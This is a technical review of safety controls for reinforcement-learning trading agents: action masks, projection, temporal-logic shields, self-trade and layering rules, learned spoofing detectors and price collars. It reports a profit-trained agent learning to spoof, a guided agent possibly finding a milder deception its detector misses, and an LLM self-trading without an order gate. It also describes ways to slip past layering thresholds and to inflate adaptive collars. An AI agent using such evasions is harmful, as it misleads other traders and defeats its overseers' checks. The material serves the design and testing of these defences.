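Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the next state offers a forbidden order with an estimated value of 5 and legal ones with values of 3 and 1. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. If the programmer masks the agent's choices but forgets to mask the target, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the agent will favor states that look valuable because of an order it can never send. More training will not fix this, because the agent never tries the order and so gets no evidence to correct the estimate of 5.

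Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, applies the mask in both places. The agent trades one currency pair at a time on hourly prices and has ten actions: hold, open a long or short position, add to either one after gains or after losses, reduce, close and reverse. The simulator recomputes the mask at every step from the current position, the free margin (the money available to back new positions) and the number of additions so far. For example, the agent can open a position only if it has none and has enough margin. The program stores each mask with its experience, so later updates use the mask that applied at the time.

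The better of Saidd's two agents used Double DQN, in which one network picks the best legal action and an older copy of that network estimates the action's value. This reduces overestimation. Trading the euro against the dollar, the agent returned 57.1% from 2022 to the start of 2025, with a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 0.77. A version with only three actions returned 33.2%, but with a much better Sharpe ratio of 2.43.

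These figures are weak evidence about masks because Saidd did only one training run per setting, measured the results on the training data, and had no unmasked agent for comparison. The paper is more useful as a description of how to build a masked trading agent than as evidence that one will make money.

Saidd also uses replacement as a second check after the mask. If an illegal action gets through, or if the margin is too small when the order is about to execute, the simulator holds the current position instead and records a violation.

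### Replacement and projection

Masking is simple when the agent chooses from a list of actions. An agent that outputs a number, such as 812 shares, has no separate logit for each size, so designers usually correct the order afterwards.

With replacement, the corrected order need not resemble the original. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two common kinds of replacement: a random choice from the allowed actions and a fixed failsafe action. A random order does no harm in a simulator, but in a live market, sending no order is easier to defend.

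Projection keeps as much of the original order as the limit allows. If $u$ is the proposed action and $s(x,\tilde u) \le 0$ is the condition that an action $\tilde u$ must meet in state $x$, the executed action is

$$\Phi(x,u) = \arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde u - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,\tilde u) \le 0$$

For a single cap on the size $v$ of a buy order, this reduces to

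$$v_{\text{executed}} = \min(v, \text{cap})$$

so a cap of 500 turns 800 shares into 500 and leaves 300 alone. With two stocks and a combined cap of 1,000 shares, a proposal to buy 800 of one and 600 of the other is 400 too many. The nearest allowed pair takes 200 off each, leaving 600 and 400.

Which allowed order is nearest depends on the units. If an order exceeds a limit on total value, the program could lower the price or the size, and which change is smaller depends on how many shares the designer counts as equal to one cent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the allowed set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed points stays inside it, which guarantees a single nearest point. A cap on price times size does not give a convex set, so it is simpler to fix the price first and then reduce the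 size.

Projection can also hide a fault. If an agent that normally buys 300 shares submits an order for 50,000, something has probably broken, but `min(v, cap)` still sends 500 and will do so again at the next step. A gateway that refused the order would at least stop the trade. Trimming makes sense for small excesses, and a firm can add a second, higher threshold above which the program sends nothing and alerts a person. The firm should also avoid trimming only one side of a hedge, because that unbalances the hedge much as a rejection does.

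### Many proposals, one executed order

With a cap of 500 shares, proposals for 501, 800 and 50,000 all result in an order for 500 and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It is a problem when the best size is well below the cap. Suppose the agent proposes 800 shares when 300 would be best. If it tries 790 or 810 instead, it still buys 500 and gets the same reward, so it has no indication that it should propose fewer.

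In the two-stock example, projection removes only part of the information. Proposals of (700, 500), (800, 600) and (900, 700) all become (600, 400), so the agent cannot learn whether to ask for less of both stocks. But (810, 590) becomes (610, 390), so the agent can still learn to shift from one stock to the other. In general, projection removes differences between proposals that are perpendicular to the limit and keeps those along it.

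How the loss shows up depends on where the designer puts the projection. These algorithms have a policy and a critic, which learns to estimate how good each action is. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

If the projection is treated as part of the market, the critic learns values for proposed orders. It should learn the same value for every proposal above 500, which leaves no slope to follow. In practice the critic is never perfect, and Markgraf and colleagues note that its errors can leave enough slope for learning to continue.

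Alternatively, the designer can make the projection the last layer of the policy network and train through it. This is a differentiable safety layer. The critic then learns values only for executed orders, and the program uses the chain rule to work out how a change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ would change the executed size:

$$\frac{\partial v_{\text{executed}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial v_{\text{executed}}}{\partial v} \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta}$$

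The first factor is 1 below the cap and 0 above it, so for a proposal of 800 shares the product is zero and the policy does not change, however good the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable result, but the two did not train equally well in practice. They compared the designs on four control tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With a policy that outputs a single action for each state, the plain safety layer did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of its training runs never converged.

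Some policies draw the action at random from a distribution instead. In one common family of these, the critic estimates the value of states rather than actions, and the two designs produce identical updates. Randomness helps if some of the draws fall below the cap. A policy that draws sizes around 520 with a standard deviation of 50 will often produce sizes such as 450 or 480, so training can compare their results. A policy centered on 800 with the same standard deviation will almost never draw sizes that small.

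Projection also changes which orders the agent tries during training. If a policy draws order sizes from a normal distribution with a mean of 450 shares and a standard deviation of 100, about 31% of the draws exceed the 500-share cap, and projection turns each of them into an order for exactly 500 shares. The agent therefore gets much more experience at the cap than at any other size.

### Crediting the proposed or the executed order

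After the program has cut 800 shares to 500 and the trade has earned 20, the learning algorithm needs a record of what happened. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four versions:

- the proposed order with the actual reward (800 shares earned 20)
- the proposed order with a penalty for the correction (800 shares earned 20 minus something)
- the executed order with the actual reward (500 shares earned 20)
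- both the penalized proposal and the executed order, as two records.

Whether to record the proposed 800 shares or the executed 500 depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy methods assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy, so recording 500 when the policy drew 800 breaks that assumption. Off-policy methods can learn from actions that some other rule chose, so they can use 500, which also describes the trade more accurately. But the critic then has no data on proposals above the cap, so its estimate for 800 shares is a guess. If the guess is too high, the policy will keep proposing 800.

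In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a simulated drone, averaged over five learning algorithms, recording the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and needed the fewest corrections. It even beat the average of agents trained with no safety mechanism. Recording the proposal without a penalty worked much worse with projection than with replacement. Recording the executed order helped with projection but hurt with replacement.

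They also found that replacement with random allowed actions outperformed both projection and masking on average. That result may not carry over to trading, because a trading agent often earns most right at its limit. A drone hovering in the middle of its safe region, by contrast, is both safe and successful, so every correction pushes it toward its goal.

### Penalizing the proposal as well

The usual penalty grows with the square of the distance between the proposed and the executed order:

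$$h = w\,\lVert u - \Phi(x,u) \rVert^2$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.0001 and a cap of 500, a proposal of 800 shares incurs a penalty of 0.0001 × 300² = 9, and a proposal of 700 incurs a penalty of 4. Both trades earn 20, so the agent's rewards are now 11 and 16, which favors the smaller proposal. Once its proposals are near the cap, the agent begins to try smaller orders and can learn that 300 is best.

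The weight $w$ matters less here than in a penalty meant to deter breaches, because the limit holds whatever the value of $w$. A poor value can still slow or distort the learning. Markgraf and colleagues found that on the pendulum task, large weights made performance significantly worse when the projection was part of the environment.

Adding a penalty to the reward does not restore the gradient lost in a safety layer, because the chain rule multiplies the penalty's gradient by the same zero. The designer has to add a term that bypasses the projection. The simpler version adds the squared distance between the proposal and its projection directly to the training loss. This pulls the proposal back only as far as the cap and ignores later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties from a given proposal. This also steers the agent away from states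 in which it would need repeated corrections, and it can move proposals inside the allowed range.

With one or the other of these additions, the safety layer matched or beat the penalized version of the simpler design on all four tasks. The second critic did better on three of them. The exception was steering around obstacles, where the shortest route runs close to the forbidden area. In trading, a market maker whose best order size is far below the cap probably resembles those three tasks. An agent that must finish a large parent order before the close is more like the obstacle task, since the largest allowed order is often the best one.

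The improved safety layers took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the program had to solve and differentiate an optimization problem at each step. Checking a single size cap takes one comparison, so the extra time matters mainly for limits that link many instruments.

The size of the corrections is worth recording in any design. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) measures it with the Lagrange multiplier, a by-product of the optimization that is zero when the limit has no effect. For the single cap, the multiplier is the excess, which is 300 for the order of 800 shares. In one of that paper's tasks, a spaceship flying through a corridor, corrections became rarer as the agent learned to avoid the walls itself. If corrections become more frequent in a deployed trading agent, the market or the agent's data has probably changed.

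### Choosing a method

A mask is the natural choice for an agent that picks from a list of actions. It wastes no training on forbidden orders, and checking even a thousand options against a size cap takes very little time. Wu and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Trading Execution*, use a list of about that length, with 20 price levels and 50 sizes. Their mask instead removes permitted orders that have turned out to be poor value, and they report transaction costs up to 16.2% lower than with other methods. A firm that uses both kinds of mask should keep them separate, because training should be free to change the mask that removes poor-value orders but must never change the one that enforces limits.

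For an agent that outputs a number, a reasonable starting point is to trim the order outside the policy, record the proposed size and add a small penalty. If the agent learns poorly this way and there is computing time to spare, a safety layer is worth trying. If a trimmed order would be dangerous, as with a hedge, sending no order is the better fallback.

Krasowski and colleagues also describe a mask for continuous actions, which rescales the agent's whole range to fit the allowed range. If the agent can output anything from −1,000 (sell) to 1,000 (buy) and orders are limited to 500 shares either way, the program halves every output, so 800 becomes 400 and 300 becomes 150. Different proposals therefore remain different after masking. But the method requires both ranges to have the same center, which is awkward for inventory limits. An agent that holds 400 shares under a position limit of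 500 long or short can buy only 100 but sell up to 900. The largest allowed range centered on zero is −100 to 100, which rules out most of the sales that would reduce the position.

Many agents choose an order type, a price and a size together. The designer can give each part its own logits, as Huang and Ontañón did in their game. For Wu and Li's grid, this would mean 70 logits instead of 1,000. But separate masks cannot express a rule that links the parts. If market orders may not exceed 200 shares and limit orders may not exceed 500, a single mask on size either forbids some legal limit orders or allows some illegal market orders. The designer can solve this by having the agent choose the type first, then computing the mask or cap for the size from that choice. The probability of the whole order is the product of the probabilities of the two steps, and the policy gradient works as before.

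### When no order is allowed

Programmers often implement a mask by setting a forbidden order's logit to a large negative number rather than negative infinity. Huang and Ontañón give −100,000,000 as an example. Sometimes every option breaks a limit. If all four orders in the earlier table are forbidden, they get the same logit, and the softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. The agent then picks a forbidden order at random, without any error message. With negative infinity, the program divides zero by zero and may crash.

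The standard precaution is to keep one action that is always legal. Saidd's agent can always hold, and Wu and Li keep "do nothing" available whatever else they remove. Trimming an order needs the same fallback. If the firm has room for only 40 more shares and the exchange's minimum order is 100, `min(v, cap)` produces an order for 40 that the exchange will refuse, so the program should send nothing. It should also always round a trimmed size down, even when the nearest round number is higher, because rounding up could exceed the firm's limit.

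Doing nothing is safe only if the limits apply solely to new orders. If a price move pushes the value of an existing position over its limit, holding it continues the breach. An old bid that is now outside the price collar can still trade if the agent leaves it in the book. The mask must allow actions that fix these problems, such as cancelling the bid or selling part of the position, even if they would break a less important limit, so the firm has to decide in advance which limits take priority.

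A projection may also have no solution, or the program may not find one in time. In the control systems that Krasowski and colleagues survey, the program then follows the rest of the last plan it verified as safe until it can solve the problem again. A trading firm could similarly prepare a short fallback routine that cancels open orders, stops new ones and calls a person. The firm should not blindly finish an old trading plan, because prices may have changed since the plan was made.

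## Blocking a sequence of orders: writing the rule and building the shield

An agent with an inventory cap of 100 shares holds 60 and has resting bids for 30 more. A check that counts only holdings would let it bid for another 40, because 60 + 40 = 100. But if all of its bids fill, the agent will hold 60 + 30 + 40 = 130 shares. When the resting bids are counted too, it can safely bid for at most 10 more.

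Other traders complete this breach, so the program has to prevent it earlier, when the agent sends its last order. Like the gateway's firm-wide check, it has to count open orders as well as holdings. Let $h$ be the agent's holdings, $b$ its resting buy orders, $s$ its resting sell orders and $L$ the cap in either direction. A new buy order of size $q$ is safe if

$$h + b + q \le L$$

and a new sell order is safe if

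$$h - s - q \ge -L$$

Resting sell orders do not make room for more bids, because the market may fill the bids but not the sell orders. A bid that the agent has asked to cancel also counts toward the limit until the exchange confirms the cancellation, because it can still trade. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for testing controls on trading agents, limits every account's worst-case position in every experiment.

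Other rules, such as one against layering, depend on the order of events. To enforce such a rule, a program has to keep a record of what has happened and compute what could happen next. A programmer can do this reasoning by hand for a simple rule, and shield synthesis automates it.

### How to synthesize a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a rule written in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step". The inventory cap is $G(h \le 100)$. A rule that an agent must not bid for two steps after a cancellation would be

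$$G(\text{cancel} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{bid} \wedge XX\,\neg\text{bid})$$

The method needs a safety rule, which is a rule whose breaches always show up after a finite number of events. "The agent must eventually finish its parent order" is not a safety rule, because the agent could always finish later.

A program then translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that reads events and changes state. The automaton for the cancellation rule has the states "free to bid", "two steps to wait", "one step to wait" and "error". A bid during either waiting state moves it to the error state.

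The designer also supplies an abstract model of the market. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, but it must include everything the market could do that does. If we ignore sales, the model for the inventory cap only needs to track the holdings $h$ and resting bids $b$. At each step, the exchange may fill any part of the bids, and a cancellation takes effect only after those fills.

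The program combines the automaton and the model into a game in which the market is an opponent that breaks the rule whenever it can. It starts from the states that already break the rule, here those with $h > 100$. It then adds every state from which the market can force a breach whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are no more to add. With 60 shares and bids for 50, for example, the market can fill all 50 before a cancellation takes effect, so that state is dangerous. The remaining states form the winning region:

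$$W = \{(h,b) : h + b \le 100\}$$

The shield allows an action only if every possible response by the market leaves the agent in $W$. When the agent holds 60 shares and has open bids for 30, the shield allows another bid for up to 10 but blocks one for 11, matching the formula. If the model had assumed that cancellations take effect instantly, the state with bids for 50 would have counted as safe, and the shield would have been too permissive for a real exchange.

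In Alshiekh and colleagues' own example, the shield has to look further ahead. A controller fills a 100-liter water tank through a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 liters can flow in each second, so opening the valve can add 6 liters before the controller can close it. The shield therefore blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. The game had 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

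The shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions, so it works like an action mask with a memory. A post-shield replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one, and can use the policy's second or third choice if the policy ranks its options. A post-shield also works with an already trained policy. During training, the policy should normally observe the shield's memory as well as the market. Otherwise the shield will sometimes block an order and sometimes allow it in situations that look the same to the policy.

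### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, a shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far could then cause a breach. Both results hold during and after training, regardless of how the agent learns.

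If the market does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. This construction counts such an event as a win for the agent, so the shield then allows any action. A trading firm should add a separate check that stops the agent when this happens.

Such events do occur. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) reports running a formally specified checker on real trading logs for two stocks. In one log, of about 15,000 instructions, the checker found a deletion that appeared before the order it deleted. A shield whose market model ruled this out would have lost its guarantee at that point. Formal descriptions of exchange rules could help designers build the market model. *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems in a Concurrent Linear Framework* (2019) gives one for the core rules of order matching.

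Synthesis can also take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the rule's length $n$, growing as fast as $2^{2^n}$, which is 256 for $n = 3$ and over 4 billion for $n = 5$. Short rules usually produce much smaller automata, like the one with four states above. Solving the game takes time proportional to the game's size, so the market model has to be small too. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods handle billions of states. An order book with ten price levels and 0 to 100 shares at each has about $10^{20}$ states, whereas the inventory cap needs only about 10,000 combinations of holdings and bids.

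Software for the rest of the process has improved. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a Python library that builds shields and connects them to standard training programs. They say that the main remaining requirement is a model of the environment, and that shielding has so far seen little use in reinforcement learning.

### Pure-past masks

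In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues avoid the game by having the designer write, for each action, a condition that refers only to the past and present. The program allows an action when its condition is true. The main operator is $S$, for "since", and $p\,S\,q$ means that $q$ happened at some point and $p$ has been true ever since. To check the conditions, the program needs only the current events and the truth value of each part of the conditions one step earlier, so its memory use does not grow during the trading day.

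They prove that these masks can enforce anything a shield can, given the same information. The mask enlarges the agent's learning problem by at most a single exponential in the length of the rule, rather than a double one. However, the designer has to work out in advance which actions would lead to a violation later. In the pure-past version of the water tank, for example, the condition for opening the valve includes "level ≤ 93", and the designer has to calculate the 93.

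This suits most trading rules, since they determine which orders an agent may send based on the orders it has already sent. Synthesis is more useful when several rules interact and a designer might overlook a dangerous combination.

### Probabilistic shields

The shields so far treat a one-in-a-million event like a likely one. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the chance of a breach within a set threshold afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the usual version can let the total risk exceed that threshold. Suppose one action carries a 10% risk of a breach each time, another carries none, and the threshold is 10% over four steps. The shield always allows the risky action, because the agent could choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$ chance of a breach.

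Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by adding the remaining risk allowance to the state, so that risks taken earlier count against later ones. Their guarantee requires the model's probabilities to be known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the model and requires the shield to keep an action available whichever permitted transition occurs.

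A probabilistic inventory check might allow a bid for 20 rather than 10, because all the bids rarely fill together. But they are most likely to fill together when the price is falling quickly, which is when the firm least wants to exceed its cap. The worst-case check takes only one addition, so the probabilistic check has very little benefit to justify its extra risk.

### Rules and markets that change

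Firms change their limits during the day, and a shield built for one set of rules may not suit the next. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) build one shield for each basic rule in advance. When the active rules change, their program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then repeatedly removes any that could leave the agent with no allowed action. In tests on robot navigation, recomputing the whole shield was up to five times slower than updating it this way. Each update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, so a firm that trades quickly would want to prepare the likely combinations before the market opens.

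Switching shields can cause a breach. Suppose the firm lowers the cap from 100 shares to 70 while the agent holds 60 and has bids for 30 more. The new shield cannot guarantee safety, because the agent would hold 90 shares if every bid filled. The firm should first cancel bids for 20 shares, wait for confirmation and only then switch shields.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, address the case where the shield's model is wrong. They write rules in a restricted form of temporal logic that avoids the doubly exponential computation time. In one test, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, an ordinary shield that enforced both rules failed in every run. The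 adaptive shield detected the false assumption, changed the first rule to require pumping only when there was no methane, and succeeded in every run.

The repair weakened one of the rules. That may be sensible in a mine, but a trading firm should not let software relax a legal limit or a hard block without review. The firm could instead use the part that detects false assumptions to stop the agent and alert a person.

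### No self-trades across venues

Two of a firm's agents might trade with each other by accident. Orders on different exchanges do not match directly, but a router may send a buy order to the exchange where the firm's own sell order is waiting. The simplest rule therefore treats all exchanges as one order book.

An order $j$ is live from the moment the firm sends it until the exchange confirms that it has filled completely or been cancelled:

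$$\text{live}_j = \neg\text{closed}_j \; S \; \text{sent}_j$$

The firm may send an order to buy an instrument at price $p$ only if it has no live sell order in that instrument, on any venue, at $p$ or below:

$$\varphi_{\text{buy}}(p) = \bigwedge_{j\,\in\,\text{sell orders},\; p_j \le p} \neg\,\text{live}_j$$

The rule applies in reverse to sell orders, and changing an order's price counts as placing a new order. For example, if one agent is offering shares at 100.50 on one exchange and prices move in steps of 0.25, no other agent may bid above 100.25 on any exchange. A market order to buy has no maximum price, so the rule blocks it whenever the firm has a live sell order. The gateway could instead turn it into a limit order just below the firm's lowest offer.

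The program only has to keep the firm's highest live bid below its lowest live offer in each instrument. The market can fill these orders but cannot change their prices, so no later event can turn an allowed pair into a self-trade. Pegged orders are an exception because the exchange reprices them as the market moves, so the program should check them at the most aggressive price they could reach. The rule also blocks some harmless pairs that no router would have brought together.

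In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions when it had only its task instructions and no gate on its orders. It never did so with the gate on. The gate reduced the amount the model both bought and sold by about 15%, but it also enforced other limits. Only 16 of its 89 rejections were for self-trades, while 63 were for exceeding a cap on the number of price levels.

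### A layering rule with explicit thresholds

A layering rule needs numbers, and Nandi and colleagues' detection rules supply a set. In one of their patterns, the agent sells while it has at least two bids resting in the book, and then cancels those bids. The bids count if each meets all of these conditions:

- its price was within three ticks (minimum price steps) of the best bid when the agent placed it
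- the agent placed it before the sale and cancelled it afterwards
- the agent cancelled it within 180 seconds of placing it
- less than 10% of it had filled

For a sale $f$ and a group $B$ of such bids, let $r_i$ be the part of bid $i$ still unfilled just before the sale. Let $d_i$ be the normal depth of the market when the agent placed the bid, measured as the median of other traders' quantities at the best bid and the best ask. The agent breaks the rule if

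$$\sum_{i \in B} r_i \ge 3 \max_{i \in B} d_i$$

In temporal logic the rule is $G\,\neg\text{breach}$. A second rule, with buying and selling swapped, covers false sell orders. A separate pattern covers a single order of this size.

The order book from the first example has 35 units at the best bid of 100.00 and 13 at the best ask of 100.50. The normal depth is 24, so the threshold is 72. An agent offers 10 units at 100.50 and bids for 40 at 100.00 and another 40 at 99.75. Someone buys the agent's 10 units, and 30 seconds later the agent cancels both bids. The bids add up to 80, so the second cancellation completes the breach.

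### Which event to block

The obvious action to block is the second cancellation, and a shield synthesized from this rule alone would block it. An agent that never cancels cannot break the rule, so the least restrictive shield blocks only a cancellation that would break it and allows everything else.

But then the agent has to keep an order it would otherwise cancel. If it has already cancelled its bid at 100.00, it can't cancel its bid for 40 units at 99.75 until that bid is more than 180 seconds old. If the price falls to 98.25 in the meantime, the bid fills and the agent has an unrealised loss of 40 × 1.50 = 60.

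Blocking the cancellation can also conflict with the inventory cap. Suppose the agent has 10 units left after its sale, and the risk managers lower its cap to 10 to stop it from buying. To comply, it has to cancel both bids, which the layering rule forbids. The conflict is worse in an emergency. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulations require trading firms to have kill switches. A kill switch that cannot cancel orders is of little use. Nandi and colleagues' gates always allow cancellations.

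The sale is no easier to block, because the agent's offer is already in the book and any buyer can take it, so the shield has to act before the sale. The designer can make it do so by adding two events that may happen in the market at any time: a buyer takes the agent's offer, or a kill switch cancels everything. The agent can then no longer rely on its bids staying in the book. Large new bids become dangerous whenever an offer is live, and the shield blocks whichever order would create that combination. With an offer of 10 in the book, the agent could add two or more bids totalling up to 71 units. If it had already bid for 80, it would have to cancel some of those bids before offering anything.

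### A lawful market maker and a careful manipulator

The rule still catches honest traders. Suppose a market maker bids for 40 units at each of two prices and offers 40 at each of two others. A buyer takes 10 units from one of its offers, the price rises, and the market maker cancels its bids to place them higher. It was willing to buy all 80 units, but its orders match the pattern. The earlier block would have prevented it from posting these quotes at all, so other traders would have had fewer units to trade against.

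A manipulator can stay just outside the rule by bidding for 35 and 36 units, a total of 71, by placing bids four ticks from the best price, or by waiting 181 seconds to cancel. Nandi and colleagues used automated search in their simulator to find order schedules that avoided their rules. They also trained a detector that caught every schedule they tested, but it also flagged 15% of a lawful large market maker's sessions.

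Tighter thresholds would catch more manipulators but also more market makers. No thresholds can separate the two completely, because the legal difference is intent. The layering rule is in effect a limit on lopsided quoting. A firm that rarely needs large quotes on one side might accept it as a hard limit, but a market maker would do better to use it as an alert.

No one appears to have published a shield synthesized for spoofing or layering. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) builds a safety layer for a learning agent that hedges financial risk, but states that it does not model spoofing.

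### Training against a learned detector

When nobody can define a behavior satisfactorily, a designer can train a program to recognize it from examples. Byrd (2022) did this in *Learning Not to Spoof*, the ABIDES study mentioned earlier, in which an agent trained only for profit learned to spoof. The simulated market contained 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. A spoofer could fool only the fast traders.

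Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it in this market. He then cut every trader's record into sequences of 20 actions and trained a neural network to recognize the spoofer's. The final detector used only two facts about each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or sell. On a test set of roughly 520,000 sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

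Next, Byrd replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent and used the detector's score $\Theta$, a number from 0 to 1, to guide it in two ways. In one version, he reduced the reward for closing a profitable position:

$$r' = r\,(1 - \Theta)$$

In the other, the agent adds each possible action to its recent history and scores the result before choosing. It then picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to

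$$e^{Q(s,a)\,(1-\Theta_a)}$$

The table gives average results in dollars per simulated day. The last column is the average for each order-book trader, leaving out the fastest.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Learning, unable to cancel | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Learning, no guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
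| Learning, reduced reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learning, reranked actions | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

The agent in the second row could only buy or sell at the market price, or do nothing. This hard limit makes spoofing impossible, but the agent made less than 1% of the unguided agent's profit. The two guided agents made about a third as much as the unguided agent, with much lower detector scores, and Byrd concludes that they had learned not to spoof.

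The last column gives some reason for doubt, because the order-book traders lost nearly 50 times as much in a market with a guided agent as in one with the agent that could not cancel. Some of this difference may come from the guided agents' wider choice of lawful orders. But the guided agents may also have found a milder way to mislead the same traders, which the detector did not recognize. The experiment cannot rule this out because Byrd measures spoofing by the detector's score. He acknowledges that the guidance can only discourage what the detector recognizes.

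Neither form of guidance is a hard limit. Suppose a spoofing action has a value of 2 and a detector score of 0.9, and the only alternative has a value of 1 and a score of 0. Reranking reduces the chance of spoofing from 73% to 31%. If the spoofing action's value is negative, reranking makes spoofing more likely, because the formula turns a value of −2 into −0.2.

A firm could make the limit hard by blocking every action with a score above some threshold. The limit would be only as good as the detector, which learned from one handwritten spoofer in one simulated market. The limit would also have to exempt cancellations, since removing an unwanted order may raise the score.

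## Setting price collars and size limits

Price collars and size limits are hard to set. Tightening one stops more mistaken orders but also blocks more of the orders that the agent ought to send.

A collar consists of a reference price $R_t$, a width $w_t$ and a rule for updating them. A buy order at price $p$ may leave only if

$$p \le R_t(1 + w_t)$$

and a sell order only if

$$p \ge R_t(1 - w_t)$$

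With a reference price of 100 and a collar width of 0.5%, the agent can bid up to 100.50 and offer down to 99.50. The program should turn a market order into a limit order at the edge of the collar. A firm may also want to refuse bids far below the reference price and offers far above it, which rarely trade but can indicate a fault.

### Choosing the reference price

The price of the last trade is the simplest reference, but a single bad trade can shift it. With a 5% collar around 100, a faulty agent can buy at 105. That trade becomes the new reference, so the agent can next buy at 110.25 and then at 115.76. Every order passes the check, although the price has risen by almost 16%. In a stock that seldom trades, the last price may also be hours old.

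The mid-price changes with the quotes even when nobody trades, but it is unreliable when the book has few orders. In the order book from the first example, suppose buyers take everything on offer at 100.50 and 101.00, and the next offer is at 140. The mid-price jumps from 100.25 to 120. A 5% collar then allows a bid of 126, although nobody else is bidding more than 100.

A moving average is harder to shift, but it lags behind the market. If the price falls steadily from 100 to 90 over five minutes, the five-minute average is 95. A 5% collar around 95 allows sales down to 90.25, so it blocks a sale at the market price of 90.

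Some controls use the market price when the parent order arrived as their reference. The agent's own trades cannot move this reference, so it helps detect an agent that is pushing the price. However, the control may stop an order that takes all day because the market has moved for unrelated reasons.

Any reference price is dangerous when it is stale. If the price feed freezes at 100 while the market falls to 90, a 5% collar blocks all sales below 95 but still allows bids of up to 105, almost 17% above the market. The program should check the reference's age and switch to another feed or refuse new orders if it is too old. The maximum age depends on the instrument, since a price that hasn't changed for a minute is normal for a quiet bond but suspicious for a busy stock.

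### Fixed and adaptive widths

Volatility is the standard deviation of price changes. US stock markets are open for 390 minutes a day on about 252 days a year, so a stock with an annual volatility of 20% has a one-minute volatility of

$$\sigma = \frac{20\%}{\sqrt{252 \times 390}} \approx 0.064\%$$

A fixed collar of 0.5% is then 7.8 standard deviations wide. If the reference is one minute old, ordinary price moves will almost never take the market outside the collar.

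If volatility triples, the same collar is only 2.6 standard deviations wide. Under a normal distribution, about 0.9% of one-minute moves, three or four a day, are larger than that. The real number is probably higher, because large price moves are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

An adaptive collar avoids these blocks by setting the width to a multiple of recent volatility:

$$w_t = k\,\sigma_t$$

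With $k$ at 7.8, the collar widens from 0.5% to 1.5% when volatility triples. The drawback is that the collar is widest when the market is most disorderly, and the agent may be causing some of that disorder.

A common way to estimate volatility is to update it every minute from the latest price change $r_t$:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \lambda\,\sigma_t^2 + (1-\lambda)\,r_t^2$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.94 and a faulty agent moves the price as far as the collar allows every minute. Each move multiplies the width by

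$$\sqrt{\lambda + (1-\lambda)k^2} = 2.14$$

so the width goes from 0.5% to 1.1%, 2.3% and 4.9%. After three minutes the price has moved almost 4%, and the collar is nearly ten times its original width. A smaller $k$ would only slow this down, because the width grows for any $k$ above 1.

A ceiling on the collar's width stops the growth. A 1% ceiling causes few false blocks, because the collar is 5.2 standard deviations wide even when volatility triples. But the agent could still push the price by 1% every minute, because the reference price moves too. A second collar around an older price, such as the average over the past half hour, would limit the total movement.

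The collar's width also needs a minimum, because in a quiet hour the volatility estimate may fall so low that the collar blocks orders after the first ordinary price move. For a stock priced at $2, the smallest price step of one cent is 0.5% of the price, so a collar narrower than that would block orders one step from the reference.

Slower updating makes it harder for the agent to widen the collar. With $\lambda$ at 0.99, each move multiplies the width by 1.26 instead of 2.14. But the estimate takes 69 minutes to reflect half of a genuine change in variance (the square of volatility), up from 11 minutes.

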